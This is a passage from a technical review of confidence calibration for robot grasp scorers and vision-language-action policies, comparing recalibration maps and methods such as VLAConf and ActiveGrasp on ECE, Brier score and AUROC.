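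Better calibration can still improve grasping in particular cases. An overfitted network may push many scores so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number, which loses their order. Miscalibration also changes the order if it differs between kinds of grasp, for instance if scores are too high only for grasps near thin edges. A planner that weighs the success probability against travel time also needs accurate probabilities. But augmentation changes the whole network, including how it ranks grasps, so better grasping after augmentation wouldn't show that calibration was the reason.

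The physical evidence on augmentation is weak. Mahler and colleagues trained three versions of their network, with no image noise, the standard amount and twice the standard amount. In 80 attempts each, the robot succeeded 78%, 83% and 86% of the time, respectively. Success increased with noise, as expected, but each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

The evidence that the order of candidates matters is much stronger. Yuan and colleagues left three grasp detectors unchanged and reordered their candidates. In physical trials on ten cluttered scenes, success rates rose from 73.4% to 88.9%, from 70.4% to 87.2% and from 68.2% to 91.0%. The reordering network added new information about the grasps, which a strictly increasing correction of the old scores could not have done.

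Calibration may affect the choice of grasp more when the robot also uses its scores to decide where to look. ActiveGrasp selects camera views by their expected information, which depends on the values of the scores. Lei and colleagues credit calibration for ActiveGrasp's 79% success rate in simulation, compared with 74.25% for the best alternative with the same number of views, a difference of 19 successes in 400 trials. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine.

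## Confidence in vision-language-action policies

A grasp scorer learns to predict success or a proxy label for it, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) policy usually learns only to imitate human demonstrations. A confidence score for such a policy therefore has to come from something it computes for another purpose, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next actions.

### From action tokens to a score

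OpenVLA, an open-source policy, describes each motion with seven numbers: six for how the gripper moves and turns, and one for whether it opens or closes. Its tokens are the bins into which it divides each number's range, and *p*ᵢ(*k*) is the probability it gives bin *k* in dimension *i*. The robot executes the most probable bin in each dimension, and Zollo and Zemel average the seven winning probabilities:

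*c* = (1/7) Σᵢ maxₖ *p*ᵢ(*k*)

The confidence score is mostly taken at the first time step, before the robot moves, because a warning is most useful before anything has gone wrong.

Other policies need slightly different calculations. MolmoAct can use several tokens for one dimension, so Zollo and Zemel average within each dimension first. UniVLA outputs four tokens that a decoder turns into a motion together, and NORA compresses a short sequence of motions into tokens. No token in either of these two policies belongs to a single dimension, so the score is the average over all tokens.

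The calculation does not take the outcome of the task into account. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) show the consequence with a two-step task in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. The first action decides the outcome, and the policy always gets it right. The second action has no effect, and the demonstrators chose it at random, so the policy correctly gives each option a probability of 0.5. The score at the second step is therefore 0.5, even though every attempt succeeds. Something similar would happen on a robot if the demonstrators had opened and closed an empty gripper at random while moving the arm.

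The score can also be too high. After a robot has knocked over a bottle, the policy may assign high confidence to its next arm movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

Zollo and Zemel argue that the two kinds of certainty are still linked, because a policy tends to be both certain and successful in familiar situations. Some evidence on this from physical robots comes from work on failure detectors, which estimate during a rollout how likely it is to fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from the policy's internal features in both successful and failed rollouts, and tests it on tasks it was not trained on. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues reused two sets of physical rollouts from that work. One contains 532 rollouts of OpenVLA on a WidowX arm, and the other contains 30 successes and 30 failures of π0-FAST on each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm.

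| AUROC on unseen tasks (physical rollouts) | WidowX | Franka |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Network trained on token probabilities and outcomes | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Best network trained on internal features and outcomes | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The average token probability ranked rollouts no better than chance, but a small network trained on outcomes could extract some information about success from the token probabilities. On the Franka rollouts, the average had a Brier score of 0.294, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, while the trained network had 0.228. Half of those rollouts are failures by design, so even a score calibrated on them would need correcting for a robot that usually succeeds.

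Success predictors trained in simulation may not transfer to a real robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a network trained on simulated OpenVLA rollouts to the WidowX arm, the network had an AUROC of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.413.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) instead trains OpenVLA itself to be more certain in rollouts that succeed than in those that fail. On 100 simulated test cases, the AUROC of the policy's least certain dimension rose from 0.45 to 0.73, averaged over three training runs. Successes fell from 58 to an average of 55, which could be chance, but this kind of training does alter the motions as well as the score. A simple linear predictor that left the policy unchanged reached 0.64, and the test was too small to establish that retraining was better. Godwin tested how well the scores ranked rollouts, but not whether they were calibrated.

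### Policies without token probabilities

Many newer policies, including π0 and π0.5, generate motions by flow matching. The policy starts from random numbers *x*₀ and shifts them in a few steps until they form a motion *x*₁. At stage *s*, which runs from 0 to 1, the network outputs a velocity. If *x*ₛ stands for the partly formed motion at that stage, the velocity it learns is

*v*(*x*, *s*) = (E[*x*₁ | *x*ₛ = *x*] − *x*) / (1 − *s*)

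The velocity points from the current numbers towards the average of the motions that could still result. The network does not give a probability for each possible motion, so there are no highest probabilities to average into a confidence score. An engineer could run the network several times from different random numbers and measure how much the motions differ, but this takes extra time at every step.

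In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a signal that needs only one run. If a single motion fits the situation, the average never changes and the path from *x*₀ to *x*₁ is straight. In the earlier example, where demonstrations pass an obstacle on either side, the path first heads for the middle and then bends to one side. Their measure adds up the changes in velocity along the path and divides the total by the average speed. Across 12 combinations of model and simulated benchmark, its rank correlation with the spread of repeated samples ranged from 0.38 to 0.83.

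The measure can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. It also shares the main weakness of token probabilities, because two equally good routes bend the path just as confusion does.

### Twenty-two simulated tests

Zollo and Zemel measured how well token scores match task success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household-style tasks. They tested four policies on four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and 10. They also tested versions of OpenVLA compressed to 8 and 4 bits on three suites each. Each of the 22 combinations of policy and suite had 500 trials, with 50 random starting positions per task. The table gives the success rate and the expected calibration error (ECE) for the uncompressed policies.

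| Policy (simulated) | Spatial | Object | Goal | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.8%, 0.088 | 88.0%, 0.060 | 75.8%, 0.151 | 53.2%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86.0%, 0.113 | 93.6%, 0.046 | 84.6%, 0.129 | 77.2%, 0.175 |
| UniVLA | 97.2%, 0.162 | 96.2%, 0.082 | 95.8%, 0.116 | 93.2%, 0.134 |
| NORA | 89.4%, 0.099 | 96.0%, 0.210 | 88.0%, 0.065 | 67.4%, 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE falls steadily as the success rate rises, but UniVLA and NORA each have their highest ECE on the suite where they succeed most often. NORA succeeded in 96% of the Object trials, and scores can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 4 of its 21 points of ECE there. At least 17 points must come from scores that were too low.

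Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference comes from the tokens. OpenVLA and MolmoAct use tokens that correspond directly to movements, while UniVLA and NORA use tokens that encode motions in a compressed form, which may weaken the link between confidence and success. A simpler explanation is that a policy's average score stays within a certain range, and ECE is low when the success rate happens to fall in that range. To test this, they replaced every score in a combination with that combination's average. The match between average score and success rate explained only part of the pattern.

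The Brier scores are less encouraging than some of the ECE values. In all 22 combinations, a constant forecast equal to the observed success rate would have had a lower Brier score than the policy. The gap is small for MolmoAct on Object (0.060 for the constant, 0.062 for the policy) and large for OpenVLA on 10 (0.249 and 0.398). The constant is computed from the same trials it is scored on, but with 500 trials this lowers its Brier score very little. In every combination, miscalibration therefore raised the policy's Brier score more than any ability to distinguish successes from failures lowered it.

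Zollo and Zemel's first-step results don't establish their conclusion that VLA policies can already provide informative confidence signals, because a score that hardly varies can have a low ECE, and the paper reports no AUROC. Recalibration might still make the scores useful if successful trials tend to score higher than failed ones.

Zollo and Zemel's comparison of ways to combine token probabilities shows that a nearly constant confidence score can have a low ECE when a policy rarely fails. When they use the largest token probability as the score, each policy's ECE almost equals its failure rate, as it would if the score were nearly 1 on every trial. For UniVLA, which rarely fails, this score has an average ECE of 0.049 and a Brier score of 0.046, both better than the 0.123 and 0.069 for the mean token probability. Zollo and Zemel use the mean because it does better across all four policies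 together.

Zollo and Zemel ran no physical trials because they considered it "prohibitively expensive" to collect enough real data to study ECE. At one rollout a minute, their 11,000 simulated rollouts would take a robot 183 hours, not counting the time to reset each scene. Physical tests of VLA policies are usually far smaller. According to *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on a real robot, most published evaluations use at most 25 rollouts per condition and give no confidence intervals. Using simulation is reasonable, but it leaves out sensor noise, delays and hardware faults. Zollo and Zemel also used publicly released versions of each policy, already fine-tuned for the suites, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

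### How the score changes during a rollout

Because a robot can often gather more information before it touches anything, Zollo and Zemel also measured calibration at 100 points between the start and end of each rollout, for the full and 8-bit versions of OpenVLA on three suites. ECE and the Brier score both improved sharply until about the middle of the task, then levelled off or worsened, in some cases nearly to their starting values. UniVLA showed a similar pattern.

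The average scores of successful and failed rollouts were also furthest apart around the middle. They converged near the end because the policy often assigned high confidence to its next motion in rollouts that had already failed.

Averaging all the scores so far, instead of using only the current one, improved the Brier score throughout the task but generally made ECE worse. Averaging helped separate failed rollouts from successful ones by giving the failures relatively lower scores, but the scores were still far too high. Near the end of the task, even the lowest-scoring group of rollouts had high scores, although almost none of them succeeded.

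Averaging can also hide a short spike in uncertainty just before a failure, because a long stretch of smooth motion outweighs it. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) calls this the averaging trap and proposes averaging over short windows and keeping the one with the highest uncertainty.

A robot couldn't directly use the finding about the middle of the task, because Zollo and Zemel located the middle from each rollout's final length, which a robot doesn't know while it is still working. In LIBERO, a rollout stops when the task succeeds or time runs out. If a success takes 200 steps and the limit is 400, the midpoint is step 100 for the success and step 200 for a failure. The failed rollout has had twice as long to go visibly wrong, so calibration at the midpoint probably looks better than it would be on a working robot.

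Zollo and Zemel show what a monitor might do with a simulated robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. The rule would stop the robot near an object if its confidence score was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one rollout, the score dropped before the robot touched the bottle, which it then knocked over. In another, the score fell below the limit during a grasp, but the robot still completed the task. They present these rollouts as illustrations, not as a tested rule.

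### Averaging over rephrased instructions

"Pick up the black bowl" and "lift the black bowl" describe the same task, but a policy may give them different confidence scores. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction, computed a confidence score for each, and averaged the scores. The robot still executed the original instruction, so the success rate stayed the same.

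| ECE before the first motion (simulated) | Original instruction | Average of 20 paraphrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | −40% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | −40% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | −24% |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | −7% |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | −3% |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | +1% |

The Brier score improved much less, by 3% to 4% for the three OpenVLA rows. With the paraphrases, three of the 12 combinations tested, which include compressed versions omitted from the table, had a lower Brier score than the constant forecast, by at most about 0.001. The paraphrases therefore seem to have brought the confidence scores closer to the average success rate without much improving how well they distinguish successful trials from failed ones.

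Zollo and Zemel attribute the gain to averaging out the effects of word choice. Another possibility is that unfamiliar wording makes the policy less certain, which lowers scores that were too high. Subtracting a fixed amount from every original score would be a useful comparison.

The paraphrases often changed the motion too. On Spatial, the first motion matched the original in all six movement dimensions only 13% of the time, though the differences were usually small. The averaged score therefore partly reflects certainty about motions the robot never makes. It is also slow to compute. For VLAConf, Huang and colleagues compared several methods on the same hardware and measured 713 milliseconds per averaged score, compared with 65 for the plain token average.

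### A separate correction for each action dimension

Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration, passes a score through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate curve for each of the seven action dimensions and then average the results. If *m*ᵢ is the winning probability in dimension *i*, the new score is

*c*′ = (1/7) Σᵢ σ(*α*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

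They had found that ECE could differ by a factor of two between dimensions, and that no dimension was always the best or the worst. (ECE for one dimension means the mismatch between certainty about, say, wrist rotation and the success of the whole task.)

Separate curves can correct the order in which rollouts are ranked. Suppose that only certainty about the gripper is related to success, and that certainty about the wrist is noise. One rollout has 0.9 for the gripper and 0.5 for the wrist, and another has 0.6 and 0.9. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.75, so the less promising rollout scores higher, and a single increasing curve applied to the average can't reverse that. A separate curve for the wrist can be nearly flat, so that the order depends mostly on certainty about the gripper.

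Zollo and Zemel tested the method on MolmoAct and the three versions of OpenVLA, each on two suites. They fitted the curves on a random 100 of the 500 simulated trials, measured ECE on the other 400, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases, and also did better than the other recalibration methods they tried.

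This is a good result for a method that fits 14 parameters to 100 trials, of which only about 14 to 29 were failures. But all 1,000 splits reuse the same 500 trials, so the small error bars measure variation between splits, not how the method would perform on new tasks. Zollo and Zemel also did not report whether the ranking improved, although it could have.

### VLAConf: familiarity as evidence of success

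Huang and colleagues designed VLAConf for policies that output no token probabilities. Like SAFE, it uses a policy's internal features, but it learns what is normal from successful demonstrations alone. FAIL-Detect, a failure detection method by Xu and colleagues (2025), also trains only on successes. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE and studies how well detection works when conditions change after training. Such detectors raise an alarm when a risk score crosses a threshold, so the score must separate failures from successes but doesn't have to be a probability. VLAConf adds a step that converts its score into a probability.

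To measure familiarity, VLAConf assigns each step of each demonstration a list of 64 random values, each either +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's features and the step number. Because the values are random, the network's best prediction for a situation that occurs *n* times is the average of *n* random lists. The expected square of each entry in that average is 1/*n*, so the squared outputs are about 1 for a situation seen once and about 0.01 for one seen 100 times. Larger values indicate less familiar situations.

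The step number matters because the same situation can be normal at one stage and suggest failure at another. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp but not after the lift.

VLAConf then summarises the unfamiliarity values so far as a single number *u*, either their average or their maximum, and converts it into a probability:

P(success) = σ(−*α**u* + *β*), with *α* ≥ 0

Only *α* and *β* are fitted to outcomes, and fitting them requires both successful and failed rollouts. In the main simulated tests of π0.5, Huang and colleagues fitted them on 50 of the 500 rollouts in each suite and tested on the other 450. At a success rate of about 91%, those 50 contain only four or five failures.

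The method assumes that success is more likely in familiar situations. That assumption could fail if a new tablecloth makes a harmless scene look unfamiliar, or if a slippery object looks just like the ones in the demonstrations.

The next table shows the results for π0.5 halfway through simulated rollouts, averaged over three suites. DeepSVDD is another model trained only on successful demonstrations.

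| Method (simulated) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on internal features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

Despite the constant's lower ECE, a robot that has to decide which rollouts to stop would clearly be better off with VLAConf.

VLAConf's advantage in Brier score may be smaller than it looks, because the methods weren't tested on the same rollouts. The Brier score of 0.094 for a constant confidence implies a success rate of about 90%. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues report a success rate of 91.3% for the rollouts that VLAConf scored, and at that rate a constant confidence would get 0.079.

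The AUROC may be too high as well, since "halfway" again depends on when the rollout ended. Failures run until time is up, so they probably reach their halfway point at a later step than most successes, a difference VLAConf could use because it receives the step number. Results for a different policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on the Goal suite also suggest this. Before the first motion, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.089, about the same as a constant prediction's. Halfway through, it was 0.007, close to perfect, but without the step number it was 0.097. Elapsed time is evidence that a robot is in trouble, but in actual use the halfway point isn't known until the attempt ends. It would be fairer to compare all rollouts at the same step, as Godwin did at steps 130 and 260 with the rollouts still running.

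### VLAConf on a physical robot

Huang and colleagues also ran 151 physical rollouts across three tasks on a Franka arm. The table's last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to each task's observed success rate.

| Task (physical) | Successes | ECE | Brier, VLAConf | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.0527 | 0.038 |
| Put duck in cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.1545 | 0.153 |
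| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.2713 | 0.250 |

The constant did better on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it because it uses the test's success rate, which nobody knows before running the test. A constant estimated from 20 earlier rollouts of each task would have expected scores of about 0.040, 0.161 and 0.263. VLAConf would then be slightly ahead on the duck but still behind on the cup and the towel.

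Predicting 0.5 every time requires no hindsight and gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcomes. VLAConf did worse than that for the towel, though with 48 rollouts the difference could be chance.

The ECE values are hard to interpret with so few rollouts. If every rollout of a task had the same chance of success, a perfectly calibrated scorer tested in ten equal groups would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 for the cup, 0.13 for the duck and 0.19 for the towel. Only the cup's measured ECE is higher than its expected value. The cup's error also appears to come mostly from scores that were too low, since at a 96% success rate such scores must account for at least 6 of the 10 points.

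The physical results don't support Huang and colleagues' claim that the confidence signal "remains informative on physical rollouts". A Brier score no better than a constant's is no evidence that the probabilities helped to tell one rollout of a task from another, and the physical test includes no AUROC or competing method. VLAConf may still rank physical rollouts well, as it did in simulation, and a better-fitted map might then turn that ranking into useful probabilities. Huang and colleagues could check the ranking by computing AUROC for each task from the scores and outcomes they already have, though the estimate for the cup task would be rough because it had only two failures.

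### Asking for help in simulation

In a final simulated test, Huang and colleagues used the scores to decide when a robot running π0.5 should get help. When confidence fell too low, a fixed expert controller took over for up to four short motion sequences, then returned control to the policy. The controller would have succeeded 97.7% of the time by itself. Without help, the policy succeeded in 88.7% of 300 rollouts on the Goal suite.

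| Success rate by share of rollouts helped (simulated) | About 10% | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSVDD | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Help at a fixed time | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Random choice of rollouts | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

Helping with the 30 rollouts (10%) that VLAConf rated riskiest produced 18 more successes and raised the success rate to 94.7%. The 95% interval was 92.3% to 97.0% with help and 85.3% to 91.7% without it, so the two don't overlap. At the same intervention rate, VLAConf's lead over DeepSVDD was only five rollouts and could be chance.

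Helping more rollouts didn't always raise the success rate. VLAConf's rate fell to 92.0% when 30% of rollouts got help, below the 94.0% for help at a fixed time. Helping every rollout gave 92.3%. Perhaps a brief takeover disturbs rollouts that were going well, or a more sensitive trigger uses up the single intervention before it is needed.

A working robot couldn't have chosen the rollouts this way. Huang and colleagues recorded every rollout without help, ranked the recordings by the highest risk reached at any point, and took the top 10%, 20% or 30%. They didn't use the outcomes to choose, and they describe the analysis as retrospective. But failed rollouts last longer, so their risk has more time to reach a high peak, and the selection may have found failures more easily than a live system would. A live test would have to set the threshold using earlier rollouts and accept whatever share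 of new ones fell below it.

The test also says nothing about calibration, because the selection used only the order of the risk scores.

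## Correcting the scores

Scorer B ranked the 100 grasps as well as C did, but its scores were far too high. An engineer with a log of B's scores and outcomes can correct the scores without retraining the network. They fit a function from reported scores to observed success rates and apply it to every new score. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, treats such corrections after training as one of three families of methods. The other two change the training itself or estimate the model's uncertainty.

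### Four maps from score to success rate

Two of the common maps work on the log odds of a score *s*, *z* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). The S-shaped function σ from the previous section turns log odds back into a probability. The table gives rough estimates of how much data each map needs.

| Map | Corrected score | Free parameters | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(*z*/*T*) | 1 | Least | Leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so can't correct a shift |
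| Platt scaling | σ(*az* + *b*) | 2 | About 100 attempts, if enough of them fail | Misses errors that don't follow its curve |
| Histogram binning | Success rate of the score's bin | One per bin | At least 10 attempts per bin, over 100 for ±5 points | Noisy values, ties within bins |
| Isotonic regression | Best non-decreasing step function | Up to one per distinct score | Several hundred attempts | Overfits, especially at the top and bottom |

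*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) fits the Platt scaling parameters *a* and *b* by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on the logged outcomes. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the scores don't change. Changing *b* multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which corrects for a different base rate. An *a* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which is not about robots, reports a fit with *a* = 0.25 and *b* = −0.45. That curve turns a score of 0.999 into 0.78. The recipe also penalises values of *a* and *b* far from 1 and 0, which is a sensible precaution for a grasping log with few failures. (A hundred picks at a 94% success rate contain about six.)

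*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that Platt scaling suits S-shaped distortions, while isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order but overfits more easily. If a scorer's confidence is accurate below 0.8 but much too high above it, no choice of Platt scaling's parameters *a* and *b* will fit both ranges.

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the map, but each bin needs its own data. The recipe's minimum of ten items per bin is low for grasps. If grasps in a bin succeed 90% of the time, all ten will succeed about 35% of the time, and the map will then give that bin a success probability of 1. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each bin would give 11/12, or 0.92, instead.

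Isotonic regression also replaces scores with success rates, but it uses the data to set the boundaries between bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a generalisation of histogram binning that minimises the squared error. Suppose six grasps with scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Corrected scores cannot fall as the original scores rise, so the method pools the success at 0.60 with the failure at 0.70 and gives both a score of 0.5. The corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.

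This correction assigns exactly 1 to every success that scores above the highest-scoring failure. If grasps at the top of the range succeed 90% of the time, an average of nine successes will score above that failure. A robot that executes its highest-scoring candidates will repeatedly choose grasps that score in this range. Fitting a smooth curve first helps. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, includes a hybrid that fits a Platt curve and then bins the result.

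### Correcting scorer B

B gives 0.99 to grasps that succeed 90% of the time and 0.90 to grasps that succeed 50% of the time. In log odds, its scores are 4.60 and 2.20, and the right values are 2.20 and 0. Platt scaling therefore has to satisfy

4.60*a* + *b* = 2.20

2.20*a* + *b* = 0

The solution is *a* = 0.916 and *b* = −2.01. The slope is close to 1, so B's error is mostly a shift. B overstates the odds of success by a factor of 11 for the easy grasps and 9 for the hard ones.

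| Map applied to B | Easy grasps | Hard grasps | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.245 | 0.254 | 0.738 |
| Temperature scaling, *T* = 3.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.127 | 0.188 | 0.738 |
| Platt scaling | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.738 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.738 |
| Ten bins of equal width | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.500 |

Temperature scaling removes only half of the calibration error, because it can lower the hard grasps' scores to 0.5 only if *T* is infinite, which would lower the easy grasps' scores to 0.5 as well. Equal-width bins, unlike temperature scaling, remove B's ability to rank grasps. Both of B's scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, so the map gives every grasp 0.70 and B becomes identical to A, with an ECE of zero. Bins with equal numbers of grasps would have kept the two scores apart.

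Platt scaling fits perfectly here because it has two parameters and B has only two scores. The fit treats the observed success rates as exact. With 50 attempts at each score, the 95% margin is about 8 points for the easy grasps and 14 for the hard ones, so new grasps with a corrected score of 0.5 might succeed from 36% to 64% of the time. To find out how well the map works, the engineer has to test it on attempts not used in the fitting, and on new objects if the robot will have to grasp them.

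### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling preserves the order of grasp scores, as does Platt scaling when *a* is positive. The robot therefore picks the same candidate in every scene as before, and AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression and histogram binning can create ties, so it is safer to choose the grasp by its raw score and use the corrected score only as the probability.

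A map that receives only the score also gives every grasp with the same score the same output. In the earlier example, it would give the same number to the boxes and bottles that scored 0.9, although only the bottle grasps ever failed. *Local Calibration* (2021) calls all four methods global because they transform the score without using the input it came from. Telling the two kinds of grasp apart requires another input, such as the object type, or several scores. Zollo and Zemel's separate curves for each action dimension could change the ranking because together they used seven numbers.

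Scorer D ranked the grasps backwards. Platt scaling would correct this by fitting a slope of −4.6, which would give D the same scores as C. Isotonic regression can't fit a falling curve, so it would give every grasp a score of 0.70. A fitted slope near or below zero is a warning that the score carries little information about success, or that something in the log is reversed.

### Fitting on candidates, using on winners

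A map fitted on all candidates may be wrong for the ones the robot executes. The earlier scorer with easy and hard scenes was calibrated over all candidates, so fitting any of the more flexible maps on them would not change its scores. But among the grasps the robot executes, those scored 0.8 succeed less often as the number of candidates grows.

| Candidates per scene | Success rate of executed grasps that score 0.8 |
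|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 16 | 70% |

The remedy is to fit the calibration map on executed grasps, which a working robot already logs. That map is correct only for the planner that produced the log. If an engineer widens the search from 4 candidates to 16, the map becomes overconfident by four points, even though the scorer and the objects stay the same. A map that accounts for object type can also change which candidate ranks highest, and then the old log no longer reflects the robot's choices.

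If the robot declines every grasp that scores below 0.5, the log contains no outcomes for those scores. A Platt curve fitted to the log still gives corrected scores in that range, but no data supports them. Attempting a few low-scoring grasps at random, as described earlier, would provide the missing outcomes.

### When to fit the map again

Recalibration methods assume that future grasp attempts will resemble the logged ones. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) describes the standard procedure as calibrating predictions on data like the training data. A new gripper breaks that assumption most clearly, because the same image and planned pose can lead to a different outcome than before.

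Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception*, simulated a parallel gripper and an underactuated hand, whose fingers adapt to the object's shape. Both used the same estimates of each object's pose, computed from real images. With one pose estimator, the parallel gripper succeeded on a bottle of bleach in 27% of trials and the hand in 77%, which multiplies the odds by nine. On a toy duck, the rates were 28% and 35%, a factor of 1.3. With another estimator, the parallel gripper did better on the duck, at 58% against 48%. No single shift in the odds would adapt a calibration map fitted to one gripper for use with the other, so a new gripper needs a map fitted to its own grasp outcomes.

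If the calibration map was accurate only on average over the old mix of objects, new objects require refitting it. A new camera may also require refitting. In *Introspective Overconfidence Prediction of 6-DOF Robotic Grasp Estimators via Multimodal Feature Fusion* (2023), Kaynar, Rexhepi and Steinbach plotted scores against computed grasp quality for two grasp estimators and two depth cameras. The pattern differed more between estimators than between cameras. This suggests checking the map at least as carefully after a scorer update as after a camera swap, although the comparison was visual and used no physical grasps. It also didn't cover a camera knocked out of position.

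Monitoring grasp outcomes can show when a calibration map no longer fits. Suppose the corrected scores average 0.95, and an alarm goes off if 90 or fewer of the next 100 grasps succeed. If the scores are still right and the attempts are independent, the alarm goes off about 3% of the time. If a worn suction cup has lowered the success rate to 85%, it goes off about 94% of the time. Replacing the worn cup is the better fix, but the engineer could also keep the old slope and refit only *b*, which takes less data than fitting a new curve, provided the change has affected all scores in much the same way.

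### Temperature scaling for a prosthetic hand

In *Grasp-HGN*, Zandigohar, Dasari and Schirner (2025) recalibrated a network that chooses one of 13 grasp types, such as a tip pinch, for a prosthetic hand. Its confidence score, the largest of the 13 probabilities, estimates how likely the chosen type is to be correct for the object, not how likely the hand is to lift it. The tests used labelled images and involved no lifting.

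Before correction, the network was overconfident over the whole range. ECE was around 0.05 or lower after each of three correction methods, and lowest after temperature scaling. With 13 classes, temperature scaling never changes which type scores highest for an image, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image gets 0.60 for its best type, with the rest spread evenly over the other twelve, and another gets 0.55 for its best type and 0.45 for one other. At *T* = 2, the first image's confidence falls to 0.26 and the second's only to 0.53. Temperature scaling can't reorder grasps in this way when the scorer has only two outcomes.

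In *Grasp-HGN*, a small network on the hand's own processor passes an image to a larger one in the cloud when its confidence is below a threshold. Zandigohar and colleagues scored these decisions as correct or incorrect and averaged the results over all thresholds. Without correction, 66.0% of the decisions were correct. Temperature scaling raised this to 69.5%. Dirichlet calibration, a multi-class relative of Platt scaling, raised it to 71.6%, the best result, although it did not have the lowest ECE. The third method, which adjusts for how densely the data cover a region, lowered it to 60.6% even though it improved ECE.

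### Correction during training: ActiveGrasp

Engineers can also build calibration into training. *Improved GQ-CNN* did so in 2018 with data augmentation, while ActiveGrasp changes what the network learns from. ActiveGrasp builds on an earlier detector, SE(3)-DiffusionFields, which adds noise to successful grasps and learns the direction back to them. Because that detector never uses failed grasps, its output does not inherently correspond to a success rate.

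Lei and colleagues gave the network two outputs, *a*ₛ for success and *a*_f for failure, and defined the confidence score as

*p*ₛ = e^*a*ₛ / (e^*a*ₛ + e^*a*_f + 2)

The failure probability has e^*a*_f in the numerator instead. The 2 in the denominator keeps the two probabilities from adding up to 1, so the network can treat a pose as neither a typical success nor a typical failure. The network learns from noisy copies of both successful and failed grasps. A ranking loss pushes the scores of successes above those of failures and stops once the order is right. A learnable temperature sets the scale of the outputs, which Lei and colleagues had found unstable during training.

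They added these parts one at a time and measured the result in two ways. In one test, the network scored grasps from a labelled dataset. In the other, it proposed its own grasps, which a physics simulator executed.

| Version (all simulated) | Average precision, dataset | ECE, dataset | ECE, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 34.7 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| With the surrounding scene as input | 66.0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
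| With the ranking loss | 83.3 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| With failed grasps | 83.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| With a learnable temperature | 87.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Most of the drop in ECE on the dataset came with learning from failures. The ranking loss barely changed ECE there but almost halved it in the simulator, probably because the network began to propose better grasps, so more of the grasps it scored highly succeeded. Training with the learnable temperature changed the network itself and raised average precision from 83.1 to 87.8, which temperature scaling after training could not have done.

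In the simulated trials of complete systems, four earlier detectors had an ECE between 0.30 and 0.40 on the grasps they executed, while the full ActiveGrasp system had an ECE of 0.02. SE(3)-DiffusionFields, one of the earlier detectors, succeeded in 233 of 331 executed grasps (70%), so scores that were too high can explain at most 0.30 of its 0.40 ECE, and the rest must come from scores that were too low.

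The comparison puts the earlier detectors at a disadvantage, because nobody had fitted their scores to outcomes in this simulator. A fairer comparison would have fitted a Platt curve to those scores using about a hundred simulated grasps, but Lei and colleagues report no such test. Their 0.02 is also the best result from four settings of a constant used in choosing camera views, and the other three gave 0.04 to 0.06. Even 0.06 is far below 0.30, so the improvement over the uncorrected scores is real in simulation.

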